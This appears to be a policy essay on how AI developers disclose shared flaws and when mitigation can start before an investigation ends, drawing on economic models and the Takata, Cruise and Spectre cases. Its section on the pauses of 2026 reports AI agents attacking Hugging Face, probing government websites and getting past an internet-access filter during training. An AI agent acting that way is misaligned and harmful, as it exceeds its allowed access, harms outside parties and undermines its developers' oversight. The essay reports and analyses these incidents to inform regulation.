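Rivals may also have a common interest in preventing regulation. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two companies competing for an investor's money. Each chooses beforehand how accurate its reports will be, from 50 per cent, which is useless, to 100 per cent. If investors learn too little from the reports, a regulator can impose a costly disclosure rule.

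A company can publish reports that don't change investors' decisions. Suppose an investment has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the investor's money and otherwise loses all of it, while a safe alternative returns the original sum. A bad report deters the investor only if the company's reports are right more than 60 per cent of the time. Below that accuracy, the company can disclose regularly without losing any investment.

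The threat of regulation makes companies disclose more, but mostly just enough to avert it. When regulating is a heavy burden for the authorities, two companies can avert it by disclosing the same amount. When the burden is lighter, often they can avert it only if one discloses a lot and the other free-rides. If each waits for the other to disclose more, the authorities regulate anyway. Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest that problems of this kind may explain why self-regulation fails. Hedge funds, for example, did not increase their transparency enough to avert new laws in the United States and Europe.

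The threat of regulation can sometimes work better than regulation itself. For investments with a moderate or low risk of failure, one company may disclose everything, leaving investors better off than under regulation. That would reassure an AI regulator less, because an investor can choose the more open company, but the public remains exposed to a flaw in the less open one.

A developer may stay silent about a rival's flaw to protect the whole industry from a new rule. Suppose it would gain $6 million in new business by exposing the flaw, but the news would make the rule more likely, and the rule would cost it $30 million. It stays silent if the news raises the chance of the rule by more than 20 percentage points. If the government has already decided to introduce the rule, the news doesn't affect that chance, and the developer exposes the flaw. Rivalry can therefore give a regulator more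 information once the basic rules are settled.

However, not all developers oppose rules. OpenAI, for example, asked Congress for mandatory ones. A developer can support having rules and still want them to be mild.

### What competition law allows

Companies that agree with each other to hold back can break the law. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing, from 1953 on, not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial, and the settlement restricted how they exchanged technical information. For years it also limited their joint statements to regulators about emission standards.

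Such an agreement can look ordinary. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes pollutants from diesel exhaust. They agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

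Neither case makes it illegal to share safety information. In 2014 the two American competition authorities said that companies could exchange technical details of cyber threats without much legal risk, since such details differ from prices or business plans. A warning that a certain kind of prompt defeats a safeguard seems similar to those details. An agreement to postpone a model's release, give regulators identical answers or leave a topic out of everyone's reports carries much more legal risk, even if the companies sincerely believe it improves safety. A warning to a rival can also reveal commercial secrets, such as launch plans if it names an unreleased model.

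The legal risk is lower if each developer reports separately to the regulator and the regulator passes on what the others need. The regulator can remove launch dates and customers' names first, and no developer has to make an agreement with a competitor. If the regulator wants a joint pause, ordering it under a law that allows this is safer for everyone. Separate reports are also better evidence, since nobody has had a chance to align them.

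### A joint study that nobody can end

Developers might lawfully investigate a shared flaw together under a regulator's supervision, and they would then have to decide when to stop. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) considers several parties who watch the same public evidence accumulate. In one application, the parties are trying to influence a decision-maker, and collection ends only when all of them stop.

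Suppose three developers want a study to last six, 12 and 20 months, respectively. The last column uses the earlier example of a suspected flaw, in which acting immediately costs society $40 million and waiting *T* months for a decisive answer costs $(5*T* + 20) million.

| Who can end the study | When it ends | Expected cost to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 6 months | 50 |
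| Any two | 12 months | 80 |
| All three together | 20 months | 120 |

When all developers must agree to end a study, the most patient one determines when it ends. Letting any one of them end it saves time, but it leaves the decision to the least patient, and a developer could stop as soon as the evidence happened to look favourable. Zhou finds that the parties learn too little when any one of them can stop, and possibly too much when all must agree.

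The table simplifies Zhou's model, in which the parties respond to the evidence instead of choosing dates. Sharing control also makes each party less willing to continue, because waiting is worth less to a party that can't be sure of stopping when it wants to. The developer that would study for 20 months on its own may therefore be willing to stop sooner, so 20 months is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. This effect disappears if a party's decision to stop is final, because the last party left then has full control.

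Under unanimity, adding a party or making the parties' interests less alike tends to bring out more evidence, and in the least informative equilibrium it never brings out less. Zhou's result therefore agrees with Gentzkow and Kamenica's on the amount of evidence, but each added developer is also one more that can prolong the study. Zhou deliberately leaves out the incentives of the decision-maker, who can neither stop the study nor act before it ends. In the example, even the shortest study is worse for society than acting immediately. The model therefore supports questioning more developers, but gives a regulator no reason to let them decide when the questioning ends.

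### When a rival's warning looks like a trick

Developers could also warn each other directly. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, considers two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, both laboratories fear losing the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together. A laboratory that shows only its most alarming evidence can also destroy the other's trust in anything it shares.

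A laboratory will give a rival's warning less weight if it suspects the rival's motives, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a shared danger. An honest rival would send a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not, so a warning raises the laboratory's estimate to 69 per cent. Now suppose the laboratory suspects that, in half of the cases where an honest rival would have stayed quiet, this rival would send a warning anyway to slow it down. The same warning then raises the estimate to only 30 per cent. A laboratory that acts only above 50 per cent would act on the warning if it trusted the rival but not if it had this suspicion, although the danger might be equally real in both cases.

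A developer can reasonably suspect a rival's warning, since RCA's warnings about FM radio served RCA. In the 2026 model, a warning is most credible when the recipient is close to being able to verify it. A developer should therefore send the steps needed to reproduce the problem along with the conclusion. A regulator can also reproduce the result itself before passing it on, which removes the motive to slow a rival but takes time. If the danger is urgent, the regulator could send the warning immediately, labelled as unverified, and test it afterwards.

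### Bad news at once, good news later

A regulator that collects reports from several developers has to decide what to tell each one about the others. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, study a similar choice. In their model, people decide when to adopt a new technology that may be good or bad. Each would like to learn from others' experience first, but if everyone waits, there is no experience to learn from. A public body sees the evidence that early adopters produce and decides when to release it.

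Its best policy is to publish bad news immediately and hold back good news until a fixed date. Bad news stops people from making a mistake, so delaying it does harm. Good news mostly leads people to do sooner what they would have done anyway. If they expect good news soon, they wait for it, and the evidence takes longer to appear.

When a public body holds back good news, its silence also becomes a good sign. Suppose people think there is a 60 per cent chance that a technology is good, and early use would by now have exposed a bad one with a probability of 63 per cent. If the body publishes only bad news, hearing nothing raises the estimate to 80 per cent. If it also publishes good news, and a good technology would have produced some with the same probability, hearing nothing leaves the estimate at 60 per cent. People are therefore more willing to go ahead when the body publishes only bad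 news. Knoepfle and Salmi point out that some clinical trials work similarly, with researchers reporting serious side effects immediately and publishing the benefits at the end.

The people in this model adopt a technology rather than build it, so the result only partly applies to developers. The case for sharing bad news is strong, since a developer that hears of a flaw elsewhere can check its own models. Good news needs more care, because if a regulator asks four developers to test for a flaw and announces that the first three found nothing, the fourth may not try very hard. The regulator could withhold clean results until all four have replied. However, it shouldn't encourage developers to treat silence as reassuring. In the model, people see bad evidence as soon as it exists and the public body releases it, but AI incidents have gone unnoticed for months.

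### The same signal in several places

Reports that each seem minor can be alarming together. Mehta's proposal borrows from bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators began to watch for risks that many banks shared as well as checking each bank separately. Developers and outside testers would send reports in a standard format to a government clearing house like the one O'Brien and colleagues designed. Its staff would rank the reports by the possible damage, whether anyone had confirmed the problem, and whether similar signs had appeared at other developers. In Mehta's example, a method of getting past the safeguards on one developer's agents also works on other developers' agents before any developer has finished its own review.

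When several developers report the same odd behaviour in the same month, the coincidence can be strong evidence of a common cause. Suppose each of four developers has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour in any month, for unrelated reasons. Two or more would see it in the same month about once in six years, and three or more about once in 170 years. A regulator that receives three such reports for one month should therefore look for a common cause immediately.

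The common cause may lie outside the models, as it did with Irregular's tests. The regulator must also compare the dates of the incidents rather than the dates of the reports, because one developer's disclosure prompts others to search their records, which produces a burst of reports about incidents that happened months apart.

Mehta would start with a voluntary scheme and acknowledges that neither of the American agencies he considers can require developers to send reports. Such a scheme works least well for flaws that several developers share, since one developer's missing report can hide the pattern. Mehta would also keep the groups that respond to reports independent of the developers. Developers' staff could serve in rotation but would step aside when a case involved their employer. That rule could exclude most of the experts when a flaw is shared.

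### What would settle it

The theories make different predictions about dates and sources, which a regulator could check.

| What to look at | If rivalry brings facts out | If developers wait for each other |
|---|---|---|
| Who first reports a flaw in a public model | Often a rival | The developer, a victim or an outside researcher |
| Reporting lag for flaws that several developers know they share | Shorter than for other flaws | Longer, followed by a burst of reports |
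| When a developer learned of its flaw, if it reports soon after a rival | After the rival's report, through a new search | Before the rival's report |
| Detail in voluntary reports | About the same whether or not a new rule is likely | Greater when a rule is likely, then lower once the threat has passed |

Most of these comparisons require the date each developer first learned of the problem. Few public accounts include it, but a regulator could require it in every incident report. New York's 72-hour deadline will soon allow another comparison. If developers have been waiting for each other, the deadline should shorten reporting delays most for the flaws they share.

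Irregular's notice in late July comes closest to a natural experiment, because four developers learned of one problem at about the same time. Their public disclosures came as much as seven weeks apart, which suggests that sharing a flaw did not make them race to publish. But publication matters less here than when each developer told a public body, and for Google no such date is public. If Google told a regulator in July, only the public had to wait. If it told no regulator until September, regulators waited too, and Google's part of the facts came out no sooner even though three other developers had the same problem.

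## Can mitigation begin before the investigation ends?

A slow investigation matters less if mitigation doesn't have to wait for it. Companies and regulators have often begun to mitigate a danger before they understood its cause. Whether this saved time or did harm depended a lot on how easily they could reverse the step and whether it still worked if their theory was wrong.

### Takata's airbags

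The Japanese company Takata made inflators, the metal canisters that fill an airbag with gas in a crash. Some burst and fired metal fragments at people in the car. The problem began in May 2004, according to *Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (Borris, 2015). Borris worked on the case at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

Takata did little in response to the early warnings. A timeline from the U.S. House of Representatives (2015) shows that in June 2005 the company received photographs of a burst inflator, judged the rupture an anomaly and ran no physical tests. After Honda reported three more ruptures in 2007, Takata tested about 42 inflators from cars on the road and found no problems.

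Honda began a recall in November 2008 on the theory that a press in one Takata factory had made bad propellant, and widened the recall several times as the theory changed. According to minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2009 that covered only the scope and timing of two recalls and ended six months later. A 2013 recall relied on two more theories about factory errors. These recalls removed some dangerous inflators, but they didn't cover cars whose inflators had been made without factory errors, and the owners of those cars were not notified.

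Between August 2013 and May 2014, six inflators burst in hot, humid parts of Florida and Puerto Rico, at least three of them in cars that had not been recalled. NHTSA then persuaded Takata and the carmakers to replace inflators in Florida, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. According to NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A; Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015), the campaign was also meant to supply used inflators for testing, so the mitigation helped the investigation.

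### The dispute over a national recall

In November 2014, after a driver's airbag failed outside the humid areas, NHTSA told five carmakers to replace driver-side inflators nationwide and told Takata to declare a defect. Takata refused on 2 December. Its *PE14-016; Response to Recall Request Letter* (2014) objected that the law put this duty on carmakers and makers of replacement parts, and that Takata had had only two working days to reply. The company promised to expand its testing and to act if the results showed a wider defect.

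Takata's argument from the evidence was stronger than it may sound now. NHTSA had cited two ruptures outside the humid areas. One was in a car already covered by a recall, and the inflator from the other had been thrown away before anyone could examine it. Takata estimated that about 320,000 of the 8 million inflators in question had deployed over eight years, so two ruptures meant a rate of about six per million deployments, or one rupture every four years. About one driver-side rupture in ten killed someone, so at that rate a national recall would have prevented one death in roughly 40 years.

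But the estimate was an average over the past, and the inflators became more dangerous as they aged. It also included only reported ruptures. Takata pointed out that it had tested 1,057 inflators from outside the humid areas without a rupture. That result cannot rule out a true rupture rate of one in 350, about 450 times Takata's estimate.

Takata was also less trustworthy than NHTSA knew. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to wire fraud and admitted that it had given customers false test data from 2000 to 2015, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan (*Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*). The figures in the letter may still have been accurate. By late 2015, independent testers had largely confirmed the patterns in Takata's results on returned inflators.

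Takata gave in on 18 May 2015, 173 days after NHTSA's demand. The U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged that nobody had yet established the cause. Takata's refusal delayed mitigation by less than 173 days, because BMW, Fiat Chrysler, Ford, Honda and Mazda had already begun national driver-side campaigns, starting in December 2014.

### A phased recall with the cause unknown

Ten carmakers had meanwhile formed the Independent Testing Coalition and hired Orbital ATK, an aerospace company, to find the cause. The recall went ahead before they had found it.

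On 3 November 2015 NHTSA ordered twelve vehicle manufacturers to follow a common schedule for replacing about 23 million inflators. By then, ruptures had killed seven people in the United States and injured at least 92. The agency wrote that it was "unknown when, or if, root cause will ever be definitively determined". But it knew that old inflators and those that had spent years in hot, humid places burst most often, and that ruptures on the driver's side were the deadliest. It could therefore decide which cars to repair first without knowing the root cause.

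The order of repair mattered because replacements were scarce. Takata alone would have needed at least 27 months to make them. Manufacturers had to have enough parts for the most dangerous group by 31 March 2016 and for the other two main groups by the end of that year. The target for finishing repairs in all three groups was the end of 2017. As an interim mitigation, some drivers received a new inflator of the same defective type. It would be safe for a while because the propellant took years to degrade, but these drivers would need a second repair, targeted for the end of 2019.

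Under a separate settlement the same day, NHTSA could order a recall of the remaining inflators unless Takata established the cause or showed that they were safe (NHTSA, 2015). The deadline was the end of 2018 for inflators without a drying agent and the end of 2019 for those with one. Further study could therefore no longer delay a recall indefinitely. NHTSA also used the settlement to add 5 million inflators to the recall over the following two months, after new test failures and incidents on the road.

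The coalition got its answer in February 2016, when Orbital ATK's *Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* found that ruptures required three conditions together: propellant with no drying agent, years of exposure to heat and moisture, and an inflator casing that let moisture in (Fortune, 2016). In May, NHTSA confirmed the finding and announced the recall of another 35 to 40 million inflators.

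Mark Rosekind, the agency's head, said that acting in 2015 put the recall a year ahead of where it would have been if the agency had waited for the research (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2016). He was praising his own agency, but the dates support him, since the manufacturers filed their national defect reports in May and June 2015. Repairs sped up by less, because some manufacturers had no parts until late 2015 or early 2016. Acting early also meant that some owners had to visit the dealer a second time. These inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States, and the years spent on factory theories probably did more harm than the six-month dispute with Takata.

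General Motors obtained a longer delay by asking NHTSA in 2016 to excuse it from replacing the inflators in its large pickup trucks and SUVs. GM said they were safe because of their design, and it paid for more research. NHTSA (2020) denied the request, which covered about 5.9 million vehicles, in November 2020. GM had reported no ruptures in those vehicles, so the delay may not have hurt anyone, but their owners bore the risk while GM postponed an expensive repair.

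### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

An early report can speed up mitigation only if it includes the part of the incident that needs mitigating. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Under the version of the requirement in force in 2023, companies had to file a first report within one day and an update on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asked them to describe events before, during and after the crash.

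On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, neither Cruise's one-day report nor its ten-day report mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.

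The omission was important because a human driver had caused the first collision. Because the report left out the dragging, it described a car that had braked for someone thrown in front of it, which gave readers little reason to ask for a fix.

But NHTSA had better evidence than the report. The next morning, Cruise staff tried to show officials a video of the crash, but the part showing the dragging didn't play. They sent a copy the same day. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, treats the false report as a crime even though the video showed what happened. A regulator with hundreds of reports to read would probably start with the written summary.

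Mitigation came from California, which withdrew Cruise's licence to run driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise then suspended driverless trips across the country and, about a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Newsday. The federal penalties came about a year later, when Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in September 2024 and a $500,000 criminal fine that November. Losing the licence had already stopped Cruise's business in San Francisco, so California's power to suspend the licence was probably a stronger threat than the fines.

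### Ninety days, then publication

Outsiders set deadlines for software companies to fix security flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and allows time for a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, generally allows 90 days and publishes the details if there is no patch by then. Since 2021, if the company patches in time, the team has waited another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the update. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

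*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that companies took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix flaws found by Google's Project Zero team, down from about 80 days three years earlier. The team's disclosure deadline may have helped, but companies also became better at patching in those years.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, companies were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment as before. If half of all flaws would otherwise be patched within 50 days, an increase of that size would mean half were patched within about 20 days, assuming the chance stays constant over time. The study used past cases rather than an experiment, and the flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest.

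Publishing a flaw also helps attackers, so a deadline enforced by publication works best when users can protect themselves, for instance by turning off a feature. It works less well when the flaw lets people extract instructions for a weapon from an AI model. A regulator could keep the deadline but respond to a missed date by restricting the model instead of publishing the flaw.

### Spectre and Meltdown

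Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, let a program read data that should have been out of its reach, such as another program's passwords. Google researchers reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the Meltdown findings followed. Under the 90-day rule, the deadline would have been 30 August, but the companies agreed to keep quiet until 9 January 2018 because a remedy required changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services. After outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and began to work out the reason, the companies published on 3 January, 216 days after the first report.

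Mitigation began before the flaws were made public, but only among those who had been told about them. The largest cloud companies had months to protect their machines, while smaller ones and the US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws when the public did. Intel told Congress in February 2018 that it had informed only companies that could help protect users, and that it knew of no attacks using the flaws. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Intel's early contacts included Chinese companies, which made the government's exclusion look worse. Members of Congress complained that agencies had lost time to protect their systems.

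The long embargo has no known victims, and the difficulty of the repair was a fair reason to extend it. But that difficulty doesn't explain why the companies left the government out, since they could have warned officials in confidence.

The repair also went wrong. On 22 January, Intel told customers to stop installing its first processor update for one type of Spectre because it made some computers restart unexpectedly. Microsoft then released a separate update that turned that protection off. The companies had prepared for seven months and still released a bad fix, but they could undo it within days.

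### The pauses of 2026

Two AI developers also acted before they knew the facts. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking skills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

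OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Outside investigators had published their reports on the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, so this hold lasted roughly as long as the first investigation.

Another failure followed 23 days later, on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, which may not have been the one it had held back in August. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the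 summer.

In each case the developer knew that its models had done something dangerous, but didn't know how often or whether its safeguards would prevent the next attempt. No regulator ordered the pauses, and the developers could resume work without outside approval. OpenAI said it would restart after the September pause once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Takata, by contrast, had to satisfy NHTSA by a date set in advance.

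The pauses show that a developer can stop expensive work within days. They are weaker evidence that developers would do so whenever the public needed it, since both companies were under intense public scrutiny. Neither has published what the pauses cost, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies gave up. Replacing airbags in the Takata recall gave investigators more inflators to test, whereas Anthropic's halt to outside evaluations left investigators with less evidence about what the models could do. A regulator could ask a developer to move such evaluations to a better-isolated system instead of ending them.

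### Which AI mitigations are easy to undo

AI developers can undo most of the steps they might take against a suspected danger, but a few are permanent.

| Mitigation | How easily a developer can reverse it | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a model's internet access or tools | Within minutes | Work that customers or staff could not do |
| Pausing a training run | Within hours or days, from a saved copy | Lost time and the cost of idle chips |
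| Postponing a release | At any time | Sales, and possibly a lead over rivals |
| Returning to an older model | Quickly, if the older model is still available | Improvements in the newer one, including safety fixes |
| Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks rely on | Slowly | Disruption, and customers who have moved elsewhere |
| Deleting a model or its records | Never, unless copies exist | Evidence that investigators may need |
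| Publishing how a flaw works | Never | Secrecy |

Even an easily reversed step can be expensive. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each to run, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $67 million. The developer can often reduce the loss by using the chips for other work.

Postponing the publication of a model's weights is easy to reverse, unlike publication itself. If a possible danger emerges shortly before a developer plans to publish, even fairly weak evidence may justify a short delay. The same evidence would not justify deleting the model, which would also destroy the best way to find out whether the danger was real.

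Most of the easy steps also work without a full diagnosis. An agent without internet access can't break into an outside company's server, whether its tendency to do so came from training or from a badly configured test. Honda's first recalls did depend on a diagnosis, because they protected only the cars that fitted the theory of what caused the defect.

### When acting early would have been wrong

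Takata's newer inflators contained a drying agent, and NHTSA had to decide whether to recall those as well. In May 2020 it declined to require a recall of 56 million of them, and the carmakers' testing group was to keep monitoring them on the road, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Will Not Require Automakers to Recall 56M Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2020).

One reason to object to the decision not to recall these inflators was that the main study, by Northrop Grumman, had data from the road only for inflators up to about six to ten years old. The head of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the decision consistent with NHTSA "doing the least possible" (quoted in Transport Topics, *NHTSA Opts Not to Recall Takata Air Bag Inflators*). The agency reconsidered the question in September 2021, when it opened a formal investigation of the inflators (NHTSA, 2021).

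So far, the decision to wait looks right. In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with such inflators, including 1.1 million in the United States, after tests and computer models showed early signs of decay. Neither company knew of a rupture, according to *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (2026). A full recall in 2020 would have replaced roughly 50 inflators for every one in this recall, though that ratio may fall because other carmakers are still testing theirs. Waiting was also safer than it would be for AI, because propellant decays over years, whereas a new version of a model can behave differently within weeks.

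The American swine flu programme of 1976 is a clearer case of acting too soon. After an outbreak at an army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. Officials stopped the programme after about ten weeks, but they couldn't reverse the vaccinations already given. Making the vaccine and storing it would have let them wait to see whether the virus spread before vaccinating people.

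An early step can also help when the suspicion behind it is wrong. In the 1980s, American drivers complained that the Audi 5000 accelerated by itself. Audi fitted a lock that kept the car in park until the driver pressed the brake. NHTSA concluded in 1989 that drivers had probably been pressing the wrong pedal, a mistake the lock helped to prevent. The accusation hurt Audi far more than the lock did, and the company's American sales fell by more than 80 per cent between 1985 and 1991.

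These cases are all famous, which makes them a poor sample of alarms. Suppose companies face 100 alarms, of which 10 are real, and people write histories of nine real alarms and nine false ones. A reader of those histories would conclude that half of all alarms are real. In the earlier example of a suspected flaw, a regulator that believed this would wait at most four months for a decisive test. At the true rate of one in ten, it could reasonably wait 36 months.

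The bias can also work in the opposite direction. When early mitigation prevents harm, no one can identify the people it saved, such as the drivers saved by the 2015 recall, so the precaution may look like a waste of money.

### The records that would measure it

A regulator could avoid both biases by recording every alarm that meets a fixed standard, including those that come to nothing. For each one, it would need

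- the date when staff first suspected a problem and what they knew then,
- the dates on which each restriction began and ended, who made those decisions and on what evidence,
- the number of runs or users exposed before, during and after the restriction,
- incidents and near misses in each of those periods, with the date of the event as well as the date of discovery,
- the cost of the restriction, including lost sales and idle chips,
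- what the investigation eventually found.

The number of runs matters because a pause reduces incidents simply by reducing activity. If a restriction halved Anthropic's rate of about one break-in in 47,000 test runs, investigators would need more than two million runs before the restriction and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Near misses are probably more common than break-ins, so counting them would let investigators detect a change sooner.

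Comparing incident rates before and after a restriction could still mislead, because developers tend to impose restrictions just after a bad month, and the next month would often be better anyway. They also search their records harder after an incident, which makes the earlier period look worse. If several developers plan to introduce the same low-risk safeguard, the regulator could have them start on different, randomly chosen dates and compare incident rates between those that have started and those that have not. It should not do this when the danger is urgent, because developers assigned a later date would leave people exposed.
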